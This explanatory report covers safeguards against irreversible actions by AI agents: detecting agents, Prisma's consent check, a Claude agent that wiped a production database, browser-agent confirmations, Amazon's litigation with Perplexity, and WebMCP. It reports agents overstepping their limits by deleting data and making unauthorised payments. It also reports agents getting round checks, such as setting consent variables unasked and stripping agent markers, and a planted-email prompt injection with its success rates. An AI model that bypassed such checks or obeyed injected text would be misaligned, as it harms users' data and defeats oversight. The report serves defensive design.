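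Traces are harder to leave out by accident. When a harness starts a program, it usually sets environment variables, named values that the program can read. The software library *is-ai-agent 0.5.0* uses these and a few other signs to recognise about 30 agent products, and its rules give an idea of the upkeep. Amp, a coding agent, also sets Claude Code's marker for compatibility, and two products based on Gemini CLI inherit Gemini CLI's marker, so the library has to check for these products in the right order. It also has to check how the terminal displays long text to distinguish the agent from a person typing in older versions of Cursor. Vercel is promoting a single variable, `AI_AGENT`, for all products, which would reduce the upkeep but still rely on self-declaration.

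Any program that an agent starts inherits the same variables, so a release script that normally runs unattended can look like an agent. The variables stay on the user's computer unless some software copies them into the request. Railway's server would not have received them with the PocketOS agent's curl command. This method therefore suits tools that run on the user's machine much better than it suits a cloud host.

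A provider doesn't have to guess whether a caller is an agent or a human if the agent has its own credential. Coding agents normally run with the user's own permissions, as Prisma's *How to Use AI Safely and Responsibly* points out, so the service receives the same credential from both. If the customer gives the agent a separate one, the provider can attach limits that apply even when the agent hides what it is. The agent can still get around those limits if it finds a broader credential.

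Under Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard, the company that operates an agent signs each web request with a private key and publishes the matching public key, so a shop can verify that the request came from that company. A valid signature doesn't prove what the user asked for. The method works best for agents that run on their operator's servers, because other programs on a customer's laptop could read a key stored there.

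A provider that gives agents a separate interface, such as Railway's MCP server, doesn't have to detect which callers are agents. Abdelwahab wants agents to use these interfaces, but the PocketOS agent called the ordinary API instead.

### The reward for staying undeclared

Suppose a cloud host makes declared agents wait for approval before each deletion but carries out everyone else's deletions immediately. A coding agent that declares itself will stop more often than a rival that doesn't, and its users may blame the agent. Its builder then has a reason to drop the declaration, and so do customers who want an overnight job to finish. At least one agent framework already removes the markers that identify it as an agent before running a hosting company's command-line tool, because a marker had caused a harmless query about the current user to start a login attempt.

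The builders most likely to keep declaring their agents are the careful ones, whose agents need the check least. Suppose agents would cause 1,000 harmful deletions a year at the host, and the check prevents 80 percent of those by declared agents. If every agent declares itself, the check prevents 800. If the products responsible for 700 of the deletions stop declaring, it prevents only 240. The host would also wrongly record those 700 deletions as the work of people and scripts.

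Asking agents to identify themselves works better when they get some benefit from it. Hugging Face rebuilt its command-line tool to suit both people and agents. *Designing the hf CLI as an agent-optimized way to work* reports that, on complex tasks, agents without the tool used up to six times as many tokens as agents with it. Builders can save money by using the tool, which also identifies their agents to Hugging Face.

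### Prisma's check on detected agents

Prisma has tried both separate safeguards for agents and the same safeguards for agents and humans. It makes an *object-relational mapper* (ORM), software that lets developers define and query a database from their application's code. Its command-line tool can also change a database's structure, and one command, `prisma migrate reset`, erases the database and rebuilds its tables. Prisma meant the command for development, but Madden (2026), who leads the team that develops the ORM, admits in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that older versions suggested a reset whenever the database got into a state they couldn't manage.

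In August 2025, Prisma (2025) released version 6.15, which refuses a forced reset if it detects signs of products such as Claude Code, Cursor and Replit. According to the command's documentation, Prisma's *reset*, the agent should then warn the user that the command destroys all data, find out whether the database is for development or production, and ask for consent. It should then set the environment variable `PRISMA_USER_CONSENT_FOR_DANGEROUS_AI_ACTION` and run the command again.

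Prisma's software therefore never receives the user's answer. An agent could set the variable without asking anyone, as the models in Yao and colleagues' tests filled in a confirmation field by themselves. The check is still a useful reminder for a well-behaved model. Prisma could add it in an ordinary release because it changed nothing for people or for scripts that no agent had started.

The check covered only the commands Prisma had thought of. On 9 July 2026, Prisma removed the reset tool from its MCP server so that agents would have to use the command line and pass the check there (Prisma, 2026). Eight days later, it extended the check to `db push --accept-data-loss`, which alters a database to match the code even if that destroys data (Prisma, 2026). On 28 July, another way to get the same result came to light.

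### A production database used as scratch space

The developer of a personal website had connected Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, to the site's Supabase production database and left it to repair the database's structure. The fullest account independent of Prisma is a Russian news report by Antipov (2026), *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*.

The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of a database's structure. For this, Prisma used a *shadow database*, a disposable second database in which it replays the project's migrations (past changes to the structure). Prisma wipes the shadow database at the start of each run without asking for confirmation. Hosting companies often don't let Prisma create a shadow database automatically, so the user has to supply the address of one. The agent supplied the address of the production database.

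Prisma wiped all 22 tables and began to rebuild them from out-of-date migrations. The site lost its user records, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Two tables weren't recreated, even as empty tables, because the old migrations didn't include them. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026).

According to the database's headline, the agent "reset" the production database, but it never ran the reset command. Prisma's descriptions of its agent check don't mention `migrate diff`, so the check probably wouldn't have helped. The project may also have used an old version of Prisma. The current version no longer had the option named in the reports by April, when *fix(schema-engine): remove reference to removed --shadow-database-url flag from error message* (happinessee, 2026) deleted a leftover mention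 of it. All the outside accounts appear to rest on the developer's own Reddit post, so nobody has confirmed the details independently.

### Removing the danger for everyone

Madden cited the incident two days later in arguing for version 8, which has no reset command for agents or humans. Prisma probably didn't remove the command in response to the incident, because it was already offering version 8 for early testing under the name Prisma Next, and Madden wrote that the test version included everything he described. Removing the command also wouldn't have saved the Supabase database.

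Prisma 8 would have saved the production database because it no longer uses a shadow database. It plans a migration by comparing two saved descriptions of the database's structure, without connecting to any database, so nobody can give it the wrong one to wipe. A person could also have pasted the production address into the wrong field, and Madden's *Prisma ORM Manifesto 2026* says that such protections are "not only" for agents, because anyone who changes a database faces the same risks.

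Version 8 can still delete data. According to Prisma's *db update*, anyone who runs that command unattended must name each table or field whose contents may be deleted. The run fails if the list omits a name or includes one that the change didn't require. An agent can get past this because the error message lists the options to add, a practice Madden had criticised in older tools. But the older option allowed any data loss, whereas an agent now has to specify what to delete, for example with `--delete User`. This gives the agent another chance to notice a mistake and leaves a clear record for the customer.

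Madden also claims that version 8 stops a migration aimed at the wrong database, because each migration runs only if the database is at the version the migration starts from. This check will catch many mistakes, but not when staging and production are at the same version, as they often are just after a release.

These rules don't apply to an agent that connects to the database without Prisma. Prisma's safeguards are client-side checks that run on the customer's computer, and the database server will accept the same deletion from any program with the right password. Madden concedes that "no tool can physically stop a process that holds those keys" from running any command. Version 8 can only report afterwards that the database's structure has changed.

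Madden's proposed remedy, the Prisma Migration Runner, would put the check on a server. For databases that Prisma hosts, the Runner would hold the password, make a backup and carry out the migration. The agent would have only a token for requesting a migration.

### The price of each approach

| Cost | Protecting against detected agents only | Protecting everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Build the safeguard, then keep updating the detection | Build the safeguard and manage the change for existing users |
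| Broken scripts | Mainly scripts that an agent starts | Any script that relies on the old behaviour |
| Delay | Agents, and people the provider mistakes for agents | Every user, if the safeguard adds a step |
| Support | Questions about why a command works for one caller and not another | Many questions when the rule changes, but fewer pleas to recover data |
| Storage | Data that detected agents delete | All deleted data |
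| Data-erasure duties | Affect only the deletions that the provider holds | Affect every deletion |

Prisma's uniform design has taken far longer to reach its users. Datta (2026), in *We closed 330 of your most-requested issues with Prisma ORM 8*, still called version 8 a release candidate on 12 October 2026, more than 13 months after the agent check appeared. Upgrading is also hard work, because Prisma's guide has developers rewrite all their queries at once unless they are on version 7 and can run the two versions side by side. In September, Madden's *Is Prisma 8 Ready for Long-Lived Production Apps?* promised another 12 months of fixes for version 7, which still has the reset command. By October, the promise was 18 months from version 8's release.

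Prisma rewrote its software mainly to make it easier to extend, so protecting both humans and agents takes less work than that rewrite suggests. Railway is a better guide, because it quickly extended its 48-hour delay to cover API deletions.

Even a change like Railway's can break some scripts. A script that deletes a volume and immediately creates another with the same name will fail if the deleted volume keeps the name. It may also hit the customer's storage limit if the held data counts towards it. A provider can avoid both problems by freeing the name and excluding held data from the limit. Removing a command is more disruptive. Prisma describes the forced reset as an option for automation, so some customers' test scripts probably depend on it and will need another way to start with an empty database.

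Storage is the easiest cost to estimate. Suppose a host stores 10,000 terabytes and its customers delete 1 percent of that each day. Holding deleted data for 48 hours adds 2 percent, or 200 terabytes. At $20 per terabyte per month, that adds $4,000 a month to the $200,000 the host already spends on storage.

If agents make a quarter of the deletions, holding only theirs costs $1,000 a month and saves the host $36,000 a year compared with holding everyone's. With engineers at $200,000 a year, the savings would pay for about nine weeks of work, and keeping the agent detection up to date could easily take longer. The host would also lose protection against people's mistakes and against every agent it failed to detect.

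A hold on deleted data costs more for a host whose customers create and delete test databases all day. If they delete 20 percent of the data daily, holding everything they delete costs $80,000 a month. But the host could release deleted preview data at once and hold only production data. It knows which kind of data is being deleted, while it would have to guess whether the caller is an agent or a human. Prisma's hosting service already makes a similar distinction by removing a preview environment, including its database, after 48 hours without new code unless the customer has pinned it. It never removes a production environment this way.

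Data-protection law rarely rules out a short hold. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to act on valid requests to erase personal data without undue delay, and normally gives them a month to respond. A two-day hold fits within that, as long as the host then erases the data and any backups it kept. Limiting the hold to agents wouldn't remove the problem, because a customer may well use an agent to process erasure requests.

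### Where separate treatment is still worth having

Treating agents separately saves much more when a safeguard interrupts people. Suppose the host's customers make 500,000 deletions a year and each takes 30 seconds to confirm. Confirming all of them would take people about 4,200 hours a year. Confirming only agents' deletions, again a quarter of the total, would take about 1,000 hours. At $60 an hour, the difference is worth nearly $190,000 a year, about five times the saving on storage.

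The host could get most of that saving without detecting agents, by letting customers create a credential that requires a person to confirm every deletion. A customer who creates one for an agent has no reason to evade a safeguard they chose, and the agent gains nothing by hiding its identity. If the agent found a different credential, the 48-hour hold for everyone would still apply.

A provider may also need a check on detected agents as a stopgap. If Prisma had waited for version 8, its customers would have had no extra protection against an agent's forced reset for more than a year. But once the most obvious accidents stop, a provider may treat the stopgap as a permanent solution.

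Identifying agents is also useful for keeping records. *CodingAgentDetector.cs* in Aspire, a Microsoft toolkit for building applications, detects agents only to report which ones use the toolkit. Some agents also publish a session identifier, which a tool can read with is-ai-agent and attach to its requests. After a mistaken deletion, the provider could list everything else the agent had changed in the same session. Builders have no reason to hide their agents from this kind of record, as long as the provider doesn't use it to shut out rivals' agents.

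## Services that were never designed for machine users

Many providers don't know that agents are using their services, so they can't decide how to treat them. An agent can operate a browser or desktop program much as a person would, so it can shop on a website from 2012 or change records in an inventory system older than the web. Nobody designed these services for agents, and they often aren't maintained closely enough for anyone to adapt them now. The agent builder and the customer have to rely on whatever protections a service already has or add their own outside it.

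### How an agent reads a page and acts on it

Suppose an office manager asks a browser agent to order 100 chairs from a furniture supplier's website. The agent's software sends the model a screenshot of the page or a list of its text, boxes and buttons. The model returns an action, such as typing "100" in the quantity box or clicking a point on the page. The browser performs the action, and the cycle repeats until the model signals that the order is complete.

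The supplier can't easily tell that a model chose the clicks. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes Comet, a browser with a built-in agent called the Assistant. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Judge Smith (2026) explains that the Assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for navigating the site. Only the user's browser communicates with the shop, so the requests look like ordinary ones from a logged-in customer.

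The model also has less information about what its actions will do than it would with an API. An API request specifies its operation, but a button marked "Submit" might save a draft or place an order, and the model has to work out which. The page can change between the screenshot and the click. If a new order appears at the top of a list, every row moves down, and a click meant to cancel the third order cancels the one that was second.

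An interface written for trusted scripts is easier to read but can be less forgiving of mistakes. Suppose a stock system replaces its entire price list with whatever file it receives. The programmer who wrote its nightly update script knew this and always sent all 4,000 prices. An agent asked to update 12 prices might send a file with 12 rows, and the system would delete the other 3,988. The system's designers could rely on a programmer to test a script once and then leave it alone, but an agent may write a new script for every job.

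### Protections made for people

Warning boxes can still help, because the model reads them with the rest of the page and they may contain a fact it lacked, such as "This will cancel 14 open orders." A vague "Are you sure?" adds nothing, and the agent can click "OK" either way. Sometimes the model never receives the warning. Playwright, a widely used program for controlling browsers, cancels the browser's own pop-up boxes by default. This is safe, but a builder who sets it to accept every box so that tasks don't stall has switched off those warnings on every site.

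Undo features vary in how well they work for agents. An email program that offers "Undo" for ten seconds after sending is designed for a sender who is looking at the screen. An agent may already have moved on to its next task, and its user may be asleep. A trash folder that keeps deleted messages for 30 days works equally well for agents and people, because nobody has to be watching when the deletion happens.

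Some protections require a password, a code sent to a phone, or something else that only the account holder should have. These can work as human approval even on a site whose owner has never heard of agents, as long as the agent can't supply the password or code itself. Meta launched its assistant Muse in September 2026. Muse keeps users' credentials in secure storage and uses them without seeing them, according to Meta's announcement, quoted in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). If a site asks for the password again before a purchase, Muse may therefore be able to provide it without anyone approving the purchase.

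### When browser agents stop to ask

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all designed their browser agents to ask before some consequential actions. OpenAI published test results for Operator, its first browser agent, in a January 2025 system card. In 100 typical tasks, an early version without safeguards made 13 mistakes that users would have had to correct. Eight were easy to reverse. The other five were harder to reverse or potentially serious, and included an email to the wrong recipient and an order for the wrong food.

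OpenAI trained Operator to ask before actions such as purchases and emails. In a test of 607 tasks covering 20 kinds of risky action, it asked in 92 percent of cases on average. On email sites, Operator also paused if the user stopped watching, so the user would be there to use a ten-second undo.

When Anthropic began testing Claude in the Chrome browser in August 2025, it had Claude ask before high-risk actions such as publishing, purchasing and sharing personal data, but its examples didn't include deletion. In one of Anthropic's own tests, a planted email claimed that messages had to be deleted for security reasons, and Claude deleted the user's emails without asking. Attacks of this kind succeeded in 23.6 percent of tests without the new safeguards and 11.2 percent with them. By November 2025, Anthropic reported a rate of about 1 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 in a different test. These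 rates cover only attacks, so they don't show how often Claude deletes messages by mistake.

In December 2025, Google described its design for Gemini in Chrome. The agent asks the user before making purchases or payments or sending messages, and a second model compares each proposed action with the user's goal. The second model receives a description of the action but not the page, so text planted on the page can't manipulate it directly. This also means the second model can't use the page to check whether the agent has misread a button. Google didn't publish a miss rate with this description.

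The most recent figures are from the workplace test in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took no destructive actions but made some payments and sent some messages without authorisation. That test used simulated software, so the rates on unfamiliar shopping sites could be quite different.

### Predicting the risk of a click

An agent can't reliably ask for confirmation at the right moment unless it recognises which clicks are risky. *WebGuard* (2025) tested this recognition using 4,939 actions on 193 real websites in 22 domains. People labelled each action safe, low-risk or high-risk. An action was safe if its effects were trivial, the user could undo them immediately, and they didn't affect the user beyond the immediate context, such as typing a review without submitting it. Earlier datasets had used simulated sites or labelled whole tasks. Labelling single actions is more useful for a harness,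 which has to decide about one click at a time.

Leading models of the time predicted the outcomes of actions with less than 60 percent accuracy and recognised less than 60 percent of the high-risk ones. Training on the dataset raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, from 37 to 80 percent. It also raised the share of high-risk actions the model caught from 20 to 76 percent, which means the trained model still missed 24 percent of them.

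These results are mainly of historical interest because the models are more than a year old. OpenAI's newer figures can't show how much better models have become at labelling risky clicks, because they measure what an agent does. A model may recognise a purchase as risky and make it anyway. Even perfect labelling wouldn't catch every mistake, since "Place order" gets the same label whether the basket contains the right chairs or the wrong ones.

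### Protections added from outside

The customer and the agent builder can limit the damage without any change to the service.

| Protection | Who enforces it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted account | The service, using roles it already has | A mistake within the role |
| Spending limit | The bank or card company | A wrong order below the limit |
| Copy taken before a change | The customer or the harness | Sent messages, payments, and data the service won't export |
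| Wrapper with fewer operations | The agent builder or the customer | A wrong choice among the remaining operations |
| Person performs the last step | The customer | A mistake the person overlooks |

A restricted account is the strongest of these safeguards where the service supports it. Many old business systems have roles for junior or temporary staff. If the agent uses a clerk's login that can create orders but not delete records, the system will refuse a deletion whether a person or an agent attempts it. This doesn't work if the system has only one type of login, or if the agent can find an administrator's password.

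A spending limit works on any site that takes cards. If the office manager wants 100 chairs at $40 each, the order should come to $4,000. A card with a $5,000 limit would block an accidental order for 1,000 chairs, which would cost $40,000, but not an order for 100 of the wrong chair. It also wouldn't help if the supplier invoices monthly instead of charging a card.

Copies are particularly useful with old script interfaces. If the harness had saved the 4,000 prices before the agent uploaded its 12-row file, someone could have restored them in minutes. Websites are harder to copy because many have no export function. Without one, the harness can save only what the pages display, and a person may have to re-enter it by hand.

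A *wrapper* is a small program that holds the login to the old system and offers the agent only a few operations, such as looking up or changing a price. It can also add checks the system lacks. For the price list, it could download all 4,000 prices, change 12 and upload the complete list, and it could refuse any upload much shorter than the last. Whoever writes the wrapper effectively becomes a tool provider, with many of a provider's duties but no control over the stored data. If a redesign changes the pages the wrapper relies on, the wrapper should stop instead of guessing. The agent must also have no other way to log in.

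The simplest option is for the agent to fill the basket and leave the person to press "Place order." The person then reviews the real checkout page instead of a model's summary of it. But some pages save each change immediately or complete a purchase with a single click, so there is no final step to leave to the person. This option also works better for a few large orders than for hundreds of small ones, because of approval fatigue.

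### Whether a site may make agents identify themselves

A provider may also want to know when an agent is present so that it can add safeguards or refuse access. Amazon has been in dispute with Perplexity over this since 2025. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products weren't allowed in the Amazon store. Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025. According to Amazon's complaint, as reported in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Perplexity released an update within 24 hours that evaded the barrier.

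The dispute centres on the *user-agent string*, text in each web request that identifies the software sending it. Perplexity chose not to identify the Assistant in this string. Amazon's terms for agents, recorded in July 2026 in ConductAtlas' *Agent Transparency and Access Requirements*, require every agent to include its name in the string. They also forbid agents from imitating human typing or getting past CAPTCHAs, and require them to stay out if Amazon asks.

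Amazon is therefore asking for both disclosure and the power to exclude agents. A shop could use disclosure alone to protect customers, for instance by emailing them before it ships an unusually large order from an agent. But Smith notes that the string would have let Amazon block the Assistant, which gave Perplexity a reason not to use it.

In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction ordering Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems and destroy the data they had obtained. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that she relied on an earlier case, in which Facebook users' permission didn't protect a company called Power Ventures once Facebook had told it to stop using the site.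 The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit then put the injunction on hold.

On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction. Smith, writing for the court, concluded that the user, not Perplexity, "accesses" Amazon's computers, using the Assistant as a tool. The court was also concerned that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to criminal liability for helping Perplexity gain access. It found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon had argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method, and that it created security risks. The court did not discuss harm from mistaken orders that customers couldn't undo.

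The ruling covers only "access" under the two computer laws, on the facts before the court, so it doesn't make users responsible for everything an agent does. The court left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for the Assistant's actions, and said that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. If Amazon does that, the obligation falls on its customers, who have agreed to the terms but may not know how their agent identifies itself.

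Amazon asked for a rehearing and argued that website owners are "entitled, and best positioned, to guard against" agents' rogue actions (quoted in MLex, 2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its ruling in place on 10 September. The case had by then returned to the lower court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. Constantin reports that the complaint accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court and relies on contract law rather than hacking law. No appeals court has yet decided whether Amazon's terms can keep Perplexity's agent out.

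Amazon began blocking Muse the evening before it filed the amended complaint, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to capture customers' credentials. The Ninth Circuit's ruling may not help Meta much, because it depended partly on Perplexity's servers never communicating directly with Amazon's. According to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), Muse runs on Meta's own cloud computers, whereas Perplexity's Comet runs on the user's computer.

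Amazon is partly right that it is "best positioned", because it can hold a suspicious order from any agent and knows what the customer usually buys. But it can do this without knowing whether an agent placed the order. Amazon also has a commercial reason to keep agents out, since it earned $68 billion from advertising last year, according to TechSpot. Perplexity argues that the lawsuit is an attempt to suppress a competitor. Amazon has a stronger argument about consent, comparing shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

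The certification scheme in *Delegation Rights* is a compromise that improves on both sides' positions. A shop couldn't refuse a certified agent just for being automated, but the scheme wouldn't protect an agent that defeats a CAPTCHA or evades other access controls.

The case for disclosure as a way to prevent irreversible mistakes is much stronger than the case for exclusion, because disclosure lets a shop protect customers who use agents. Excluding agents blocks their legitimate purchases along with their mistaken ones, many of which can be cancelled or returned.

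### WebMCP as a better way in

Site owners who want agents to use their pages can make those pages easier to use correctly. *WebMCP*, a draft from the W3C Web Machine Learning Community Group edited by people from Microsoft and Google, describes a browser interface that lets a page offer tools to an agent. Each tool is a function in the page's own code, with a name, a description and a list of the inputs it accepts. The furniture supplier could offer a tool for ordering chairs, with separate fields for the model and quantity, so the agent wouldn't have to guess what "Submit" does.

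Adding WebMCP tools to a site takes less work than building an MCP server. MCP Playground Online's *WebMCP in 2026* (2026) points out that the site needs no new web address or login process for agents, because the tools run in a page the user has already opened. So a small shop could realistically add them. But somebody still has to change the site, so WebMCP doesn't help with services that nobody maintains.

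As of April 2026, the draft offered little protection against irreversible actions. It included only one of MCP's four hints, which marks a tool as read-only, and had no way to mark a tool as destructive. A tool could use a function called `requestUserInteraction` to show the user a confirmation box, but the steps for carrying it out were marked only "TODO", and the section on security and privacy was empty.

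How well that function guards against agent mistakes will depend heavily on how browsers implement it. If the confirmation box is part of the page, an agent that can click buttons can probably click "Confirm" too. A browser could prevent this by showing the question outside the page, where the agent has no control. The site would have to rely on the browser to do so, much as an MCP server relies on the host to show its question to a person.

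WebMCP tools also run on the user's computer, so the rule "never trust the client" applies. If the supplier's tool refuses orders for more than 200 chairs, an agent can ignore the tool and enter 1,000 on the ordinary order form. The supplier has to enforce the limit on its own server, where it will apply to orders from both the tool and the form. A tool call doesn't prove that an agent made it, because the draft also allows assistive technologies for disabled users to call tools.

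Few sites appear to use WebMCP so far. In April 2026, web-platform-dx's *navigator.modelContext* listed no browsers with support and put usage at about 0.000 percent of page loads. That count could miss later use because it covers the interface's original name, and specification.website's *WebMCP* says the draft has since moved the interface to `document.modelContext`. But in August, MCP Playground Online was still calling WebMCP a standard without users. WebMCP is not yet a formal web standard, nor is it on the W3C's track to become one, so a supplier that adopts it now may have to rewrite its tools when the interface changes again.
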